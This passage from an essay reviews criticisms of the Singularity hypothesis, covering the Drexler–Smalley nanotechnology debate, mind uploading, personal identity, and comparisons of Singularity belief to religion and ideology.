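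They also treat SENS as one of two influential frameworks in the field. The other, the "hallmarks of aging", lists biological processes that should speed up ageing when researchers make them worse in experiments and slow it when they make them better. The two lists overlap a good deal, so the general idea of intervening in several kinds of damage has become respectable, but the promise of thousand-year lives has not. Some specialists think the science does not yet justify even the respectable version. In *Inflated expectations*, Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024) call the current shift from basic research to anti-ageing treatments premature.

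The dispute counts against the sections of Kurzweil's book that promise an end to ageing, but not against the intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on longer lives. An intelligence explosion could instead help extend lives, because a superintelligence might be able to do the biological research much faster.

### Smalley's fingers

At the end of the twentieth century, nanotechnology seemed a more likely source of utopias than AI, which appeared to be making little progress. According to Globeistan's *Techno-pipe dreams*, Bill Joy learned from Kurzweil to connect nanotechnology with the Singularity and immortality. Eric Drexler had described nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", tiny devices that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by guiding molecules into exactly the right positions.

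Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, raised two objections to the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first was that the device's "fingers" would be too fat. It would need to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, but the fingers would also be made of atoms, and there would not be room for enough of them. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, since an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

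Drexler and Smalley argued in four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*, a cover story in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler opened by calling Smalley's target a "straw man". He said his assemblers would bring together reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded, rather than pick up single atoms, so like enzymes they would need no fingers. He cited papers going back to 1981 and a technical book, *Nanosystems*.

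Smalley apologised in case he had misrepresented Drexler. He argued that fingers would fail with larger building blocks too. He also objected that if assemblers used something like enzymes, they would need water, and enzymes working in water can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If they didn't use water, he wrote, Drexler was relying on a chemistry that nobody knew, and he asked Drexler to "tell us about this new chemistry."

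Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until the right ones collide, but in what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and arms would carry each molecule to its place. Keeping the wrong molecules apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. He thought a device could do this about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches.

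Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but said it usually won't be the one you want, because that requires all the atoms involved to move along a particular path. He had never seen a convincing reason to think that an arm could reliably carry out more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. Reliability matters because a product that takes a billion placements would contain a thousand mistakes if one in a million went wrong.

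He then accused Drexler and his associates of having "scared our children" with stories of self-copying robots, which is not an argument about chemistry.

### Who won?

Drexler won the first part of the debate. Smalley's finger objections didn't apply to what Drexler had proposed in his technical work, and Smalley in effect dropped them. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, since chemists had known since the 1980s that many enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse that claim, although some endorsed Smalley's conclusion.

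Drexler did not overcome the short-list objection. His proposal needs arms that can reliably carry out a wide range of reactions, and his evidence that they could was calculation. He claimed that *Nanosystems* had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", yet in the same letter he called an independent review "long-overdue". A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006. It found that theorists could calculate what such systems might do but couldn't predict with confidence what range of reactions or error rates engineers would achieve, and it recommended experiments. The question was then about as unsettled as it had been after Smalley's last letter.

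Smalley also declared self-replicating mechanical nanobots impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Drexler's supporters Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, points out that Smalley's fat and sticky fingers objections apply to building with molecules, not to self-replication. This is correct but doesn't help Drexler much, because his replicators had to build with molecules.

### Jones and the soft alternative

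Richard Jones, a British physicist, made a more useful criticism because he accepted that nanoscale machines are possible. Living cells are full of them. He doubted Drexler's design, which shrinks the gears, shafts and conveyors of an ordinary factory. *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (Jones, 2008), his article for *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report on the Singularity, argues that nanobots that repair the body will be "more bio than bot".

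At that scale, water behaves like a thick syrup, heat shakes everything constantly, and nearby surfaces tend to stick together. A rigid machine has to resist these effects, while biological machines use them. Proteins, for example, fold into shape as the surrounding water jostles them. Drexler's factories could avoid part of the problem by working dry and sealed off, but a robot that repairs cells has to operate inside a warm, wet body.

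The magazine overstated the article's claim. According to Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, the contents page had such robots violating the laws of physics, while the article's subtitle described them only as mostly biological. Jones had been similarly moderate in *The future of nanotechnology*, where he discussed *Engines of Creation* by name. He thought visions of self-copying machines devouring the Earth were probably wrong, but that "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits.

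Jones and Drexler disagree about which route engineers should take, and only a working device of either kind could settle it. The dispute has limited bearing on the Singularity, because Good's argument doesn't need nanobots. But some supporters who expect a takeoff within days or weeks assume that a superintelligence would quickly invent molecular manufacturing and use it to build anything. If there are few reliable reactions, or if each takes months of experiment to find, the machine might be just as intelligent but would take much longer to change the physical world.

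### Can anyone copy a brain?

*Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to the same IEEE Spectrum special report, describes with some sarcasm the promise that uploading will let people move their consciousness from one mechanical body or virtual paradise to the next and never face death, illness or bad food. Neuroscientists have mostly objected that nobody knows what would need to be copied.

Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies a roundworm, made this case in *Technology Review* in 2015. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s. They still couldn't use it to simulate the worm's mind, because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. The same year, Kenneth Miller of Columbia University argued in the *New York Times* that even preserving a brain in enough detail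 was a very long way off, and that a civilisation able to recreate the person might be thousands or even millions of years away. Allen and Greaves had given a similar reason for doubting Kurzweil's dates.

Careful supporters had already accepted part of this criticism. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 technical roadmap for whole-brain emulation lists possible levels of detail, from simple networks down to individual molecules, and they expected that a scan would have to capture more than the wiring. The dispute with Hendricks and Miller is therefore about how much more a scan must capture and how long that will take.

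There is now some evidence for both sides. In October 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation, using only the wiring and the type of chemical signal each neuron sends, correctly predicted which neurons make a fly start to feed when it tastes sugar. If wiring can explain that much, Hendricks's objection is weaker than it looked. But starting to feed is close to a reflex, and the simulated fly couldn't learn.

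In April 2025 another group published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing roughly half a billion connections, along with recordings of many of its neurons responding as the mouse watched videos. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than this sample, and a human brain is more than a million times larger. By the end of 2025 nobody had mapped an entire mouse brain in this detail. Uploading by the 2040s, which Kurzweil's followers hoped for, would require enormously faster progress in both mapping and understanding the brain.

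### Would the copy be the person?

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who was previously a biologist, objected on different grounds in "Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis", a chapter in the 2014 collection *Intelligence Unbound*, which also includes the Chalmers chapter he criticises. Pigliucci argues that consciousness is a biological process and may depend on what a brain is made of. A computer can simulate every step of photosynthesis, but it won't produce any sugar. In the same way, he thinks, a simulated brain might not produce a mind. He also argues that if the scan destroys the brain, the original person is dead, whatever happens to the copy.

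Chalmers's main argument against the first point is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. Your behaviour never changes, so if your consciousness disappeared, it would either fade gradually while you kept insisting that you felt fine, or vanish suddenly when a single cell was replaced. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that you would remain conscious throughout. Pigliucci can answer that this assumes artificial parts could do everything a neuron does, which he doubts.

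The photosynthesis comparison depends on whether thinking is more like making sugar or doing arithmetic, since a simulated calculator really does add. That seems to favour Chalmers on intelligence, because a computer can produce the designs people want from a designer. It is less clear for consciousness, which has no agreed test. Pigliucci's worry about survival is strong. If a scanner left the original brain unharmed, there would be two people with the same memories, and the original would not feel any less mortal because the copy existed. Chalmers thought gradual replacement offered better prospects of survival than a destructive scan, but he didn't claim to have settled the matter.

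Pigliucci's objections don't affect Good's argument, which doesn't require a machine to be conscious or a person to survive uploading. The neuroscientists' objections do apply to Chalmers's 2012 version, which relied mainly on brain emulation to argue that people will build human-level AI. Reasons to think emulation is centuries away weakened that version, but progress in neural networks has since given his conclusion a different basis.

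## Is comparing the Singularity to religion or ideology a serious criticism?

The promise of endless life inside a computer is an obvious reason to compare the Singularity to a religion. Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* uses the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", referring to the event in which some Christians believe God will lift the faithful into heaven. Stross and Cory Doctorow published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds* in 2012. The joke doesn't dispute any premise of the Singularity hypothesis, so nobody can rebut it, and Horgan's word "cult" and Carrico's talk of faith add little. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* calls the Singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative" in its subtitle, though the article begins by quoting Vinge's 1993 forecast.

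Scholars of religion have made the same comparison more carefully. Cole-Turner (2012), a theologian, compares Kurzweil's Singularity with the end-times beliefs that the writer Hal Lindsey popularised among American Christians. DeLashmutt, in *Immanence for Transcendence*, criticises Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler on theological grounds for expecting technology to end human and cosmic finitude. The most influential work of this kind is by Robert Geraci, who teaches religious studies at Manhattan College.

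### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live in it. Geraci found all three in popular books on robotics and AI, chiefly two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, and compared them with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. The last column of the table shows whether Good's argument contains these elements and a fourth that Geraci also discusses, the certainty of the outcome.

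| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Good people suffer under the forces of evil | Minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die with their bodies | Absent |
| A new world | God sets up a kingdom without evil | Minds live in cyberspace, and intelligence fills the universe | Absent |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload themselves into machines | Absent |
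| Certainty | God has planned it | Evolution makes it inevitable | An explosion "unquestionably" follows the first ultraintelligent machine |

The religious parallels are close for Moravec and Kurzweil, and Kurzweil has written of a "spiritual quest" and the need for a new religion. Good's argument shares only the confident tone, so Geraci's subject is the transhumanist version of the Singularity. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reviews the field, mentioning Good in passing as a forerunner and listing Vinge in an endnote among the "side contributions".

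In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) argues that the predictions matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence what the public expects of robots and which research governments and companies pay for. He does not say that the predictions are false. He reports that Kurzweil's ideas had reached *Rolling Stone*, official American reports and a new institution in California called Singularity University.

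The article does claim that these beliefs result from the apocalyptic religion that pervades Western culture. As evidence, Geraci compares the West with Japan. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese writers thus gave robots a place in religious life without promising an apocalypse. According to CenSAMM's *artificial intelligence and apocalypse*, the web page of a 2018 conference, Geraci also found such ideas practically absent from India.

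This is better evidence than the resemblance alone, since two sets of ideas can be alike without one causing the other. But Japan and India differ from the United States in many ways besides religion. Geraci also says that the few Indian believers are growing in number as science fiction and internet access spread, so exposure to the books may matter as much as a Christian background. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies Geraci's work to current talk about AI and begins with the same two authors, Moravec and Kurzweil.

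### Is belief in the Singularity an act of faith?

In their chapter for the volume by Eden and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the more ambitious claim that belief in the Singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith rather than good evidence. They meant the belief that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. They compared it with belief in the resurrection of Jesus, because both events are momentous, unseen and distant in time.

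They allowed three possible bases for believing in such an event: a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable, direct perception, or faith. Nobody has perceived a Singularity, so a supporter who doesn't rely on faith needs an argument. They considered Good's argument the best and examined Chalmers's three-premise version of it. They agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but tried to show that the premises are not even probable, which would leave only faith.

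They began by showing that the first premise, that people will create human-level AI, isn't certain. In the symposium on Chalmers, Bringsjord had claimed that human minds can solve problems no ordinary computer can. That claim is at least logically consistent, so the premise could be false. This is correct but proves very little, because no forecast is logically certain, not even that the sun will rise tomorrow.

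They argued that the premise isn't probable because people had been trying to formalise reasoning since Aristotle, and a toddler still used language better than any machine. They also said that no computer in 2012 could turn the mathematical description of a simple function into a working program. They admitted that this "isn't much of an argument", and the language and programming examples are now out of date. Vinge had already said in his printed reply that the programming task sounded feasible with the computers of 2012.

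Their argument about the word "intelligence" was better. Supporters predict that machines will exceed human intelligence, but the three authors searched supporters' writings for an explanation of what the difference would be and found none. They argued that someone who can't say what the difference is can't know that it will probably arise. Vinge answered with what he had called "weak superhumanity" in 1993, a machine that can pass for a human in conversation and runs much faster than a brain. That is a definite standard, but only for speed. It can't be used to recognise the stronger kind of intelligence that Vinge also expected, so the objection still applies to that kind.

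The label "fideist" causes a separate problem. Suppose someone thinks each of the three premises has a 60 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. Every premise is then probable, so this person passes the authors' weakest test for a rational belief, although the argument gives its conclusion a probability of only

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent.

Someone else is sure of two premises and gives the third even odds. For that person, the argument makes a Singularity 50 percent likely, yet believing in it counts as fideism because one premise is no more likely than not. So the label doesn't measure how well an argument supports its conclusion. A commenter in the Less Wrong discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* complained more simply that Bringsjord had promised to debunk arguments for the Singularity while accusing the people who made them of having only faith.

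Anissimov's reply focused on the idea that minds are more powerful than computers. He said that few academics accept it, and that people who want humans to be special look for arguments to support that wish. The first point is a fair response to the paper's further claim that this idea leaves room for reasonable doubt. The second attacks the critics' motives, which is what supporters of the Singularity dislike about comparisons with religion. Vinge's more general reply was more useful. He said that nobody can prove claims about future technology in advance, so planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

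The chapter is serious criticism because it states Chalmers's argument accurately and gives reasons for doubting the first premise. The comparison with Christianity adds nothing to those reasons, and the chapter states that its conclusion "in no way implies" that the Singularity won't happen.

### Proudfoot on software immortals

In the neighbouring chapter, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticised Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Bostrom for what she called "techno-supernaturalism", the belief that people will live forever as software. She compared their promises to those of the medieval rabbi Maimonides, who wrote that living people can't comprehend the bliss of the world to come. Bostrom had likewise described a posthuman joy that humans "cannot fathom". Proudfoot objected that a promise nobody can understand has little content.

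Her strongest argument is logical and does not depend on the religious parallels. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern of information, so whatever has your pattern is you. Suppose a laboratory makes two working copies of Anna's mind and runs them in different cities. If both copies are Anna, they must be the same person, but they are plainly two people.

A defender could say that each copy is only partly Anna, so "this copy is Anna" is half true. Proudfoot answered with an argument from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If it is indeterminate whether the copy is Anna, the copy has a property that Anna lacks, because Anna is determinately Anna. Two things with different properties can't be identical, so the copy isn't Anna.

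In a reply printed after the chapter, Heylighen called this "analytic nitpicking". He argued that personal identity is too vague for such rules, and that he is the same person as forty years ago because his body and personality have existed continuously. A mind that a machine reconstructs decades after death lacks this continuity, so he also rejected resurrection by computer. Like Chalmers, he had more hope for gradual replacement.

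Proudfoot accused Kurzweil of faith in a precise sense. Kurzweil admits that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him. This contradicts the pattern theory, but he says his philosophy is still based on it. The contradiction is real, but keeping the theory isn't obviously faith, since scientists often keep a theory with known problems until they have a better one.

At the end of the chapter she suggested that the Singularity helps people cope with their fear of death, citing terror management theory, a psychological theory that explains religious belief the same way. She added in a footnote that this explanation doesn't falsify the Singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. Heylighen thought no psychological theory was needed, because belief in an afterlife is so widespread that even atheists may try to reinterpret it scientifically.

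### The Singularity as ideology

Other critics are more interested in who benefits from the idea. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015), a master's thesis in English, examines Vinge's 1993 paper and his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which humanity has vanished and the survivors can't work out why. Stephens argues that the Singularity often expresses the logic of modern capitalism, but also resembles Marxism in seeing history as moving towards utopia. An interpretation that can link the same forecast to both capitalism and Marxism gives no reason to think the forecast is wrong.

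Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticized Singularitarianism along with six other movements in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the community around Less Wrong), effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their members use talk of utopia and extinction to justify building dangerous machines.

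The charge about eugenics has some historical basis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. One of Vinge's four routes, the biological improvement of the human intellect, also raises the question of who would decide which genes count as better. But Good's argument doesn't mention heredity, and the history of eugenics can't show whether a machine could design a better machine.

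Several people have objected to the grouping. Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist institute, called the theory a left-wing conspiracy theory and pointed out that some of the philosophies contradict one another. A critic who treats them as a single belief will miss some of the best criticism of the Singularity, which came from people in these circles. Hanson, for instance, moved in several of them and spent years arguing against a sudden intelligence explosion.

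Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. Engineers can test a product properly only if they know what it is for, and a machine meant to do everything has no specification to test against, so nobody can show that it is safe. This is a serious argument against building such a machine, but Yudkowsky could accept it and still believe that the machine would improve itself.

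Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as a cosmologist, disputes the forecast itself in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He criticises technology billionaires' plans for AI, space and immortality, and calls the Singularity "unscientific" and "imaginary". He argues that exponential trends such as Moore's law slow down or stop, that the brain is far more complicated than enthusiasts assume, and that intelligence isn't a single quantity. These objections address specific premises of the hypothesis, although other critics had made all three before 2013.

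### Wood's replies

In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, British futurist David Wood (2025) calls Becker's book a collection of straw men, though he gives "three cheers" to much of what it says about billionaires. He argues that today's AI systems acquired their abilities through training, without anyone first understanding the brain. He also says the shape of the progress curve is irrelevant, because what matters is whether AI gets good enough to improve the design of further AI.

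Wood is right about the brain. His point about curves is a sound defence of Good's argument but not of Kurzweil's, which depends on the trend continuing. Becker's pages on Moore's law are therefore fair criticism of Kurzweil, the hypothesis's best-known supporter, and Wood concedes that several of Kurzweil's predictions have failed.

In response to the idea that intelligence isn't one quantity, Wood imagines chimpanzees reassuring each other that humans can't be a threat because no single number measures everything humans do better. The analogy shows that a species can lose control of its future without losing on every measure, but not that machines will gain the abilities they would need to take over from people.

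Wood also complains that Becker dismisses Bostrom's views on AI because of his offensive remarks about race, and Elon Musk's because of his unrealistic plans for Mars. Wood calls the mistakes of enthusiasts, such as false precision about dates and indifference to risk, the "Singularity Shadow". In *Denying the Singularity*, a chapter on his Transpolitica website, he calls rejecting the whole idea because of these mistakes a bad error of reasoning.

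This is correct, but in the same chapter Wood draws on *The Denial of Death* by Ernest Becker (a different Becker) to suggest that some people reject the Singularity because they can't bear the thought of humanity's extinction or subordination. Terror management theory, which Proudfoot used to explain why people believe in the Singularity, grew out of the same book. If fear of death can explain both belief and disbelief, it can't help anyone decide which is right.

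### Does it matter where a belief came from?

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin. A person may come to expect an intelligence explosion by reading Revelation, or because a rich employer likes the idea, and still be correct. Comparing the Singularity hypothesis to religion therefore doesn't refute it. Becker came close to making this mistake with a related argument about interests. In a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Religion News Service, he wrote that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem, but a warning can be accurate even if it helps a company sell its products.

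The reply is less effective against a critic who only wants to explain why weak evidence persuades so many people. Suppose a reader thinks the Singularity has a 20 percent chance of happening, then learns that most of the clever people who have studied it believe in it. If 90 percent of them would believe it if it were true, and only 10 percent if it were false, their agreement should raise the reader's estimate to 69 percent. But if the idea is so attractive that 80 percent would believe it even if it were false, the estimate should rise only to 22 percent.

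Explaining why a belief appeals to people can therefore leave the number and eminence of its supporters with almost no weight as evidence. It does not weaken an argument that the reader can check, such as the claim that extra research labour from machines would outweigh the growing difficulty of research. If sceptics' doubts have a similar cause, their number and eminence should be discounted as evidence too.

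Critics still have to show that the attraction is as strong as they say. Proudfoot cited general psychological research but no study of people who believe in the Singularity. The explanation also fits some supporters better than others. Kurzweil expects to live forever, but Vinge forecast the end of the human era, and Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, a belief that a desire for comfort doesn't easily explain. A scholar of religion can rightly reply that apocalypses have always included destruction as well as salvation, but a theory that covers both hope and despair is harder to test.

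Fisher and Severini, two political theorists at Georgetown University, argue that with evidence thin, the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends more on views of history than on technical facts. They identify three questions that separate believers from sceptics: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technological progress follows over the long run.

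They also engage closely with the main writers on the Singularity. They point out that Vinge wrote in 1983 that the process leading to a Singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important", so he was surer of the outcome than of how it would be reached. By 1993 he had added the social claim that rivals would compete to build superhuman machines because the advantage would be so great. Bostrom was more careful, and in 2009 made the outcome conditional on progress continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Kurzweil, by contrast, presented the Singularity as the destiny of the universe.

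This criticism avoids the genetic fallacy because it identifies assumptions in the arguments themselves, which a supporter can defend or drop. Its main weakness is that Fisher and Severini set out to study non-technical disagreements and did not measure how much of the dispute technical facts could settle. The third question depends partly on measurement. Thorstad and Davidson disagree about how quickly research gets harder, and better data could narrow that disagreement regardless of their views on history.

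Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in a coming transformation reinforces itself. People who expect the first builder of superhuman AI to gain an enormous advantage have a reason to race to build it, and the race brings in more money and researchers. To that extent, the forecast's appeal affects whether it comes true. But enthusiasm can't change how quickly discoveries get harder to make, so it could make an intelligence explosion happen sooner only if one is possible.
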